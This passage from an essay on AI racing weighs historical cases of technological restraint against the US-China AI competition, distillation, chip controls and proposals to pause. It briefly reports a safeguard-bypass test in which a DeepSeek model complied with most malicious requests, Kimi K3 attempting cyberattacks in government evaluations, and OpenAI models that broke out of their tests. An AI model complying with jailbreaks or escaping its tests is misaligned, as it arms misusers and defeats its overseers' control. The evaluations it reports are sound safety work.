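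Anthropic's "calculated bet" that frontier AI development would be less careful without it depends on how it compares with its rivals, while "not a safe AI company" is a judgement against an absolute standard. Both could be correct, because Anthropic could be the most careful of the leading developers and still take risks that it would refuse if it had no competitors. Anthropic comes close to accepting this in its own policy, where the measures it recommends for the whole industry are stricter than those it promises to take alone.

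The statement also puts pressure on Anthropic through the mechanism Amodei describes. If researchers choose employers partly for their safety practices, a public accusation from more than a thousand people should make it harder for Anthropic to hire until it responds. Twelve days after the statement, Amodei published his proposals for legislation, with a list of voluntary steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. He had called for pacing in September, so the statement can't have prompted his plan, and nothing he wrote shows whether it affected the timing.

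## Have rivals held back from a powerful technology before?

Rivals have held back from powerful technologies before, in some cases for decades. They have also raced against opponents who had already dropped out. These older cases are useful because AI companies have competed for only a few years, too short a time to show whether restraint lasts.

### Seven months without certain experiments

In the early 1970s, biochemists learned to join DNA from different organisms, which they called recombinant DNA. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a working antibiotic-resistance gene into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. Some of their colleagues feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread drug resistance or cancer.

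In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer.

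The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and most agreed to resume the work under strict rules. Many scientists had protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, issued guidelines in July 1976. They set a level of physical protection for each type of experiment, up to airlocks and showers on exit. Some work also required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

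Researchers had plenty to gain by cheating. The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978) described the effort to make insulin in bacteria as a contest for drug-company contracts and a likely Nobel Prize. Genentech, a start-up with no income, won the contest and earned a royalty agreement with the drug company Eli Lilly, according to the National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995).

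But scientists could hardly claim a prize without publishing how they had done the work. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, learned that they had cloned a rat insulin gene using a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and one of them destroyed the bacteria. The NIH also paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money. Private companies that took no NIH money complied voluntarily, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025).

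The threat of outside control helped too. Lawyers at Asilomar warned the scientists that if they weren't careful, less well-informed people would step in (Michigan Public, 2025). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* lists conditions that seem to make self-governance more likely: an obvious risk, a government that looks ready to act, a small field, and support from gatekeepers and respected scientists. Recombinant DNA research met all of them. The study found only six historical cases that somewhat resembled AI development, so this combination is probably rare.

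The feared disasters never came, and in December 1978 the NIH relaxed its guidelines. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that the NIH also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. This gives some support to the capability-first view. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records that Francis Black of Yale had argued at an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, that precautions would slow the fight against cancer and that "it behooves us to accept some risk". Even Paul Berg, who led the call for the moratorium, said in 1977 that he didn't know whether he would do it again, according to the magazine Distillations.

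The 1974 moratorium delayed some recombinant DNA experiments by only seven months, and Genentech had bacteria making human insulin by 1978. That was a small delay to accept as a precaution against a risk nobody could yet measure. The AI pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 was about as long, but no laboratory in 1974 had reason to think that waiting seven months would leave it permanently behind.

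### Editing human embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. The editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, introduced in 2012, made this feasible for many well-equipped laboratories. *Trust in Science* describes scientists responding much as they had to recombinant DNA, with informal discussions, then a published call for a ban on certain uses, and then a larger conference. Dozens of countries prohibit heritable genome editing.

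In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) cites human genetic modification as a valuable technology that countries barely pursue. She argues that they hold back without any explicit agreement, even though using it would make them more competitive.

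As far as anyone knows, this restraint has held for more than a decade with very few breaches. But the world learned about the twins largely because He Jiankui wanted recognition. A clinic that wanted only paying customers might escape notice.

Countries have also given up little by not editing embryos. Many couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. A country that hoped to raise a more capable workforce would have to wait about twenty years for the first edited children to grow up. Barnett and colleagues make the same argument about cloning, and here it is sound. By contrast, an AI company can profit from a better model within weeks.

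Even so, the limits on heritable editing are under pressure. The health news outlet STAT found in 2026 that clinics in countries without regulation routinely offer "three-person IVF", a related technique that the United States prohibits. In November, participants in a national dialogue in South Africa discussed whether heritable editing could become acceptable there.

### A treaty that one side broke in secret

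By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had advanced biological weapons, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). President Nixon gave up the American weapons on 25 November 1969, without waiting for a Soviet promise. Britain had already proposed a treaty banning such weapons that July. The British draft banned research and provided for inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

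At the end of 1971, while negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, some designed to start producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 made Western officials suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Stronger evidence came only in October 1989, when the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. By then the Soviet Union had been breaking the treaty for more than fourteen years. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, but three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified.

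The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme just as the United States shut its own down. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes much of this expansion to domestic interests. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind after decades of political suppression, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that nobody in the Party leadership would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine.

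Soviet officials also distrusted the American renunciation. In 1972, the Soviet health minister toured former US weapons laboratories that the government was converting to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities. The FBI and the US Army also used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States still had a secret programme. Leitenberg concludes that this deception did not affect the Soviet decision. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of his book with Zilinskas, says more cautiously that the deception may have reinforced an existing belief.

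The United States destroyed its weapons in front of the foreign press, but many Soviet officials either didn't believe what they saw or had other reasons to continue. This is a serious problem for theories in which a competitor stops once it sees its rival stop, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Scientific openness didn't help much either. Three Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and concealed their connection to their country's weapons work, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025).

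The treaty still had some success. The United States never restarted its programme, 188 countries are now parties to the convention, and Imperiale and Casadevall say there is no documented case since 1975 of one state attacking another with a biological agent. Nuclear deterrence may also have discouraged attacks, so it is uncertain how much credit the treaty deserves. The treaty still has no way to verify compliance, as the UN Secretary-General complained in December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

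### The atomic bomb after Germany dropped out

In 1939 some physicists tried to keep the atomic bomb from being built by asking colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that could help Germany, but a French team published its results anyway. Time's *Doomsday* compares the effort with the recombinant DNA moratorium. Leo Szilard, who had organised the effort, later helped persuade President Roosevelt that the United States should study the bomb, and Roosevelt approved a full programme in October 1941.

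Szilard had good reason to worry, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission. But in June 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a large bomb programme, which they expected to take too long and to use labour and materials they needed elsewhere. The Americans didn't know this. In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of US economic output.

By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main laboratory, left because his reason for joining, fear of a German bomb, no longer applied. No other scientist is known to have left the project for that reason. The others kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. Fear of a rival explains this later work much less well than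 it explains the project's start. By then the project had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan and gaining leverage over the Soviet Union, and many of the scientists wanted to see whether the bomb would work.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, from uranium mines to reactors. Inspectors would look for cheating, and no country could veto a punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted all countries to ban and destroy the weapons first and set up controls later.

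Each government asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. Neither side's actions inspired trust. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific within six weeks of Baruch's speech. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, helped by information its spies had stolen from the Manhattan Project.

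### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American officials feared that it would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States. Such a force might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. The United States rushed to build missiles of its own. By 1961, satellite photographs and other intelligence showed that the United States was far ahead. According to Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the air force, the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States about forty.

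The discovery didn't end the build-up. By 1967 the United States had installed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. As with the atomic bomb, the original reason for hurrying had gone, but the programme had gained other supporters and purposes. Satellites eventually helped with restraint by letting each side count the other's launchers, which made the first US-Soviet limits on nuclear missiles possible in 1972.

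Belfield and Ruhl's *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"* draws on nuclear history to argue that fears of falling behind can be overblown and costly. The warning is sound, but some feared rivals are real. Western governments badly underestimated the Soviet biological programme, and many American officials expected the Soviet Union to take years longer than it did to build an atomic bomb. Since governments have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals, reliable information about a rival is very valuable before deciding to race or stop.

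### Were the abandoned technologies worth having?

The literature on restraint offers many possible counterexamples if people who think racing is inevitable reply that countries gave up only technologies that were unprofitable or easy to replace. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas lists radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and a proposed bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He also notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered.

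Grace adds civilian examples, including a US ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria. The ban lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. This is good evidence that safety concerns can hold back something valuable, but it also shows that caution can do great harm.

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, but says many need much more analysis. Some probably aren't restraint. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a view that petrol cars were more masculine, but weak batteries seem at least as good an explanation. A government cancelling an aircraft because it's too expensive is also weak evidence that it would give up something it badly wanted.

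Maas's best reply is that people judge the value of abandoned technologies in hindsight. Unbuilt inventions leave few records, and historians may assume that a cancelled project would never have worked. The history of biological weapons supports his argument. Nixon ended the American programme just as it "had finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort", according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, and the Soviet leadership plainly thought such weapons were worth having.

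This reply answers the claim that abandoned technologies had no value better than the claim that they had substitutes. Some Soviet officers argued at the time that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, so that judgement doesn't depend on hindsight. Several countries that gave up nuclear programmes also had a substitute, the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Recombinant DNA is the clearest case of restraint over a technology that was both valuable and hard to replace, but scientists only delayed that research and then regulated it.

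History therefore refutes the claims that rivals always build powerful technologies as fast as they can and that fear of a rival proves there is a race. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that rivals won't jointly give up a technology for long if it offers large, quick advantages and has no substitute. The closest test of that claim is the Baruch Plan, which failed, but one failure can't show that every such agreement would fail.

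Joint and unilateral restraint also have different records. In a comment on Sharpe (2025), *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Carl Shulman supports international agreements to reduce nuclear arsenals but opposes NATO unilaterally destroying all its nuclear weapons, because Russia and China could then threaten it. The United States could safely give up biological weapons alone because it kept its nuclear weapons. A country that gave up advanced AI might have nothing comparable to fall back on.

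### How AI compares

In the table, "yes" means that a condition favoured restraint. The scores are rough judgements about the periods discussed above.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Embryo editing | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons, 1946 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people or countries could build it | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Waiting cost them little | Yes | Yes | Yes, for nuclear powers | No | No |
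| Developers couldn't profit along the way | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A funder or regulator could stop violators | Yes | In many countries | No | No | Within a country |
| Outsiders could detect cheating | Mostly | Partly | No | Only with inspectors | Partly |
| Experts and the public broadly supported limits | Experts did | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Maas notes that technologies were easier to abandon when they took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing profitable before they were finished. AI companies can sell each new model, which pays for the next one. The main advantage for governments trying to restrain frontier AI is that it needs enormous numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can afford. They could monitor large data centres more easily than the small laboratories that can edit an embryo, although they would still need to know what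 the chips were doing.

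## Is the United States locked in a race with China?

The United States and China are competing over AI, but there is little public evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence first. American officials still describe the competition as a race the United States has to win, and cite this as a reason not to slow down. A rival government is harder to restrain than a rival company, because no regulator has authority over both countries.

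### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence will automate research and compress decades of military progress into a few years. He compares the effect to the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 on the Iraqi side. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He expects this to hold even against a nuclear power, because swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its nuclear weapons.

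He fears that China's rulers would use such power to make their rule permanent, with robot police and soldiers who never disobey. He thinks a close race would be the most dangerous kind, because neither side would dare to stop for safety. He therefore wants the democracies to build a long lead and use part of it to proceed more cautiously. He expects an early treaty to fail, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it.

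The US government adopted much of this language. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with President Trump's statement that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The full text, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), tells agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI. But it also calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

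Officials have since put the case more bluntly. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche said the country must not lose the race, as IANS's *US cannot lose AI race to China* (2026) reported. Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

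The case for racing has five premises:

1. A country can gain a decisive advantage over all others from AI.
2. China is trying to gain one.
3. The leading country can keep its lead.
4. The winner can control what it builds.
5. An American win would be much better than the alternatives.

### Would a lead be decisive?

The Gulf War comparison depends on how much AI speeds up military research. If research ran ten times faster, a two-year lead would be worth 20 years of ordinary progress, and an eight-month lead nearly seven years. If it ran twice as fast, an eight-month lead would be worth 16 months, which would rarely decide a war between large powers.

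The coalition in 1991 had also already built its weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites historical work by Ding and Dafoe suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and notes that robotics has progressed slowly. It also questions whether any single step in AI would be enough for one country to dominate another. A country at capability level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

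China's nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of their control systems aren't connected to any network, so hackers could not easily disable them. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence (discussed in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

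Cyberattacks are the best example of an advantage that needs no factories. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, says if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. That would have been a serious advantage, but well short of the world domination the first premise describes.

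The prospect of a decisive advantage is dangerous even if the advantage is illusory, because a government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before that happened. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start a war over a threat that many officials still regard as science fiction, but they think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is a likely place for such a crisis. Aschenbrenner's own account of the race also predicts strong incentives to strike first, which are one of the main reasons to avoid racing.

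### What is China aiming for?

China wants to be a leading AI power. Anthropic says the government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that the Chinese military is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic also describes a policy called AI+, which prioritizes spreading AI through the economy and the state, and an official focus on "embodied intelligence", or AI in robots and other machines.

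These policies show that China is trying to use AI widely, which isn't the same as trying to build superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues find that China's public statements and behavior don't obviously suggest it is trying to do that. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

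The financial evidence supports the same conclusion. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index, puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion. Chinese state spending is harder to measure, but Anthropic itself says Chinese laboratories lack the revenue and capital to compete at the frontier.

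Public statements can't rule out a secret programme, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. But a secret attempt at superintelligence would need enormous numbers of advanced chips, and executives at Chinese AI companies say they don't have enough for their ordinary work. When the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced its best model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, it said anyone would be able to download the weights. A government that wanted a monopoly on the most powerful AI would be unlikely to allow that. Anthropic reports that other Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private, though they might be doing this simply to make money.

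American policy doesn't look like an all-out race either. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The government would be unlikely to do this if it believed its survival depended on staying ahead.

China could still start to race because it thinks the United States has started. Arbel and Tokson describe this as a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive steps look aggressive to the other. Even proposals to slow down can look hostile. When Americans argued in September 2026 about whether to slow AI development, Chinese experts said both sides wanted to contain China, according to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was relaying a Chinese state newspaper,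 so this is better evidence of official messaging than of what Chinese leaders privately think.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most measurements put the best Chinese models several months behind the best American ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and compared its results with DeepSeek's own. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks the gap over time with an index of many tests. David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", gave an estimate on television, reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026).

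| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and public US models, on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek | The same model, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Sacks | The two countries' overall position | 6 to 9 months |
| Stanford's AI Index | Scores of the best models | 2.7% |

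The 2.7% gap is consistent with the others. When two models score above 90% on a test, a small difference can reflect many months of progress. DeepSeek's figure is lower mainly because of the tests it used. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen, so the private test is probably the better guide.

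Kimi K3 shows the same split. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it came third on a widely used index of general ability, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. It did much worse at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so six and seven times.

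These comparisons mostly cover released models. If American laboratories have stronger unreleased models and Chinese laboratories don't, the real American lead is longer. The lead has lasted since 2023, which supports the third premise, but it has never been close to the two years that Aschenbrenner wanted.

### Chip controls and smuggling

The United States has a much larger lead in chips than in models. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that found Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. US rules bar the sale of the most advanced chips to China, and the United States and its allies also restrict the machines needed to make them. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected China to make enough chips of its own and thought electricity would be the tighter limit. So far, chips have held China back more than he predicted.

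Chinese models are only months behind American ones, which is surprising given US restrictions on chip sales. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese companies evading the chip rules and copying American models. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the rules cover the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

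Anthropic estimates that tighter rules and less copying could extend the American lead to between 12 and 24 months. The company sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would profit from such rules. A third explanation for the small gap is that Chinese laboratories have learned to do more with fewer resources. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. If efficiency accounts for much of China's progress, closing the loopholes would extend the lead by less than Anthropic estimates.

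### How distillation lets followers catch up

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This costs far less than working out from scratch how to produce good answers. The developer does this without seeing the stronger model's weights, but it still needs a fair amount of computing power.

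Companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

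Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). It is a standard technique, but that doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing systems. A US official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

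Chinese companies can also learn from American ones without copying any outputs. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. But competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Theft is also possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means a company can stop the most determined state attackers.

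An American company that speeds up may also speed up its Chinese rivals. Suppose Chinese laboratories working alone would reach some capability in month 36, but can copy it seven months after an American company releases it. If the American release comes in month 12, the Chinese laboratories match it in month 19. If the release comes in month 18, they match it in month 25. The American lead is seven months either way, and it shrinks only if the release comes after month 29.

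That is the extreme case, in which China's progress depends entirely on copying. If Chinese laboratories copied nothing, a six-month American delay would shorten the lead by six months. The fairly steady gap that Epoch AI found fits both cases, because two countries advancing independently at the same speed would also stay the same distance apart. China's progress probably depends partly on copying, so an American delay would shorten the lead by less than the length of the delay.

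Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last. The West has kept its advantages in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, because both depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. The United States can therefore expect to hold its lead in chips longer than its lead in any particular model. Anyone who wants to stay ahead should care at least as much about security as about speed. Aschenbrenner, who wanted the laboratories locked down urgently, agrees with his critics on this.

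### Would the winner be in control?

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of a race: the United States could lose, the race could lead to war, or humans could lose control of the AI. Losing control would make winning worthless, because a system that nobody controls gives its builder no advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why racing makes this more likely. A developer is safe as long as its AI stays within the range the developer knows how to manage. Testing can show that a model is about to leave that range, but the warning helps only if the developer can then stop, and a racing developer has given up much of its ability to stop. Racing also leaves less time for research. If it doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

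The first and fourth premises also conflict. A lead of a few months is most likely to become decisive if AI rapidly improves itself, since the leader would then pull away before anyone could copy it. But humans are also most likely to lose control of AI that improves itself rapidly, which makes the leader less likely to benefit from its lead.

Supporters of racing can repeat Anthropic's argument that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and add that those models may help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept some of this but answer that several dangers have no technical fix. Even if AI obeyed its owners perfectly, it could help a small group seize power, and a country losing the race might still refuse to accept defeat peacefully.

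They summarise the argument with a table of payoffs like those in the simple two-company game. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| View of the race | Both hold back | One races (racer, rival) | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 each | 4, 0 | 2 each |
| Allowing for the dangers | 3 each | 4, 0 | 1 each |
| Also doubting a decisive advantage | 3 each | 3, 0 | 1 each |

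In the last row, racing and holding back have the same payoff if the rival holds back, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing still has the higher payoff if the rival races. A country that took its rival's choice as fixed would therefore have some reason to race, even if the critics' numbers are right.

Their case depends on whether American restraint would change what China does. Suppose China would hold back only 10% of the time if the United States raced. With the last row's payoffs, racing would then be worth 1.2 to the United States, and holding back would be worth more only if it raised the chance of Chinese restraint above 40%. If China would hold back half the time even against an American race, that threshold would rise to 67%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe American restraint would have a large effect, since China doesn't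 appear to be racing yet, but nobody has measured it. They also allow that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, which would strengthen the case for holding back.

### Would a Chinese lead be worse than haste?

Anthropic argues for an American lead mainly on the grounds that AI could make repression easier. Dictators have always needed people to watch, arrest and punish their opponents, and those people can refuse. AI could remove this limit. The Chinese state already uses facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to control the population of Xinjiang, and better AI would make such systems cheaper and more thorough.

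Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the government tests. These results are good evidence about misuse by customers, but weaker evidence about loss of control, where American companies have also had serious failures, including the OpenAI models that broke out of their tests.

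Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also produce a dictator in the United States. They add that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. The research funding in the Action Plan is some evidence against the second claim, but Hegseth's remark supports it.

The risk worth accepting to keep China from leading depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be. Suppose that without racing, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that ruins everyone, and that if there is no catastrophe, the United States has a 60% chance of ending up ahead, which racing would raise to 80%. Suppose also that a future led by the United States has a value of 1 and a catastrophe has a value of 0. If a future led by China has a value of 0.3, racing is worthwhile as long as it adds less than about 15 percentage points to the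 risk of catastrophe. If that value is 0.8, the limit is just under 4 points. People who agree on all the technical facts could therefore still disagree about whether to race.

But people can want an American lead without wanting American laboratories to move faster, because a country can also stay ahead by making it harder for its rival to follow. Anthropic's paper recommends chip controls, stronger action against distillation and wider use of American AI, and the first two would lengthen the lead without requiring any American laboratory to skip a test. The paper also says that calling the competition a race is misleading, because there is no finish line. However, chip controls and action against distillation also give China more reason to think the United States is trying to hold it down.

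### Spending a lead on caution

Aschenbrenner says a country with a long lead could "cash in" part of it, for example by delaying six months at a critical moment to make sure that a new system is safe. If China didn't slow down and copied nothing, that delay would cut a 24-month lead to 18 months, and an eight-month lead, about what CAISI measured, to two. A two-month lead, as DeepSeek's figures suggest, would become a four-month Chinese lead. The United States would need a reliable measurement of its lead before deciding to delay.

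The United States could already accept shorter delays without losing its lead. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed would use two or three months of an eight-month lead. But if companies had to wait after each of three major advances in a year, the delays would total six to nine months. The lead might then disappear, unless China relied on copying American advances and so slowed down too.

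The national lead also doesn't belong to any one company. Arbel and Tokson observe that the top laboratories change places in the rankings almost every month. An American company may be eight months ahead of China but only a few weeks ahead of its nearest American rival, so it can't stop for six months without losing its own position. A law that made all American developers wait at the same time would solve this problem without China's agreement. Opposing such a law because of China therefore makes it harder to use the lead for the purpose Aschenbrenner gives.

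The promise is also doubtful because a country stands to gain more by continuing as it gets closer to superintelligence. Officials who won't slow down with an eight-month lead may therefore not slow down with a two-year one. Sacks cited a lead of six to nine months as a reason to avoid heavy regulation. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought Congress was unlikely to pass significant safety legislation before a major incident.

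The promise would be more credible if Congress wrote it into law ahead of time. The law could name the test results that would trigger a delay, set the delay's minimum length, and have an independent body such as CAISI measure the gap with China. Companies would have to protect their models' weights well enough that China couldn't steal them during the delay. The government could also publish the rule so that China knew in advance when American laboratories would stop. American officials say the country must stay ahead, but they haven't said how large a lead it would need before they would let it slow down.

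## What can be learned only by deploying first?

A law can specify in advance which test results would trigger a delay, but it works only if its drafters know what to test for. Some dangers become clear only once people use a technology. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) described this general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive.

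*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why people know little about a technology's effects early on. The technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as people build it into products, sell them widely and come to rely on them. That reliance also makes the technology difficult to control. A town could easily have banned cars in 1900, but few residents had a reason to. By 1960 residents knew about smog and traffic deaths, but their homes and shops were built around driving.

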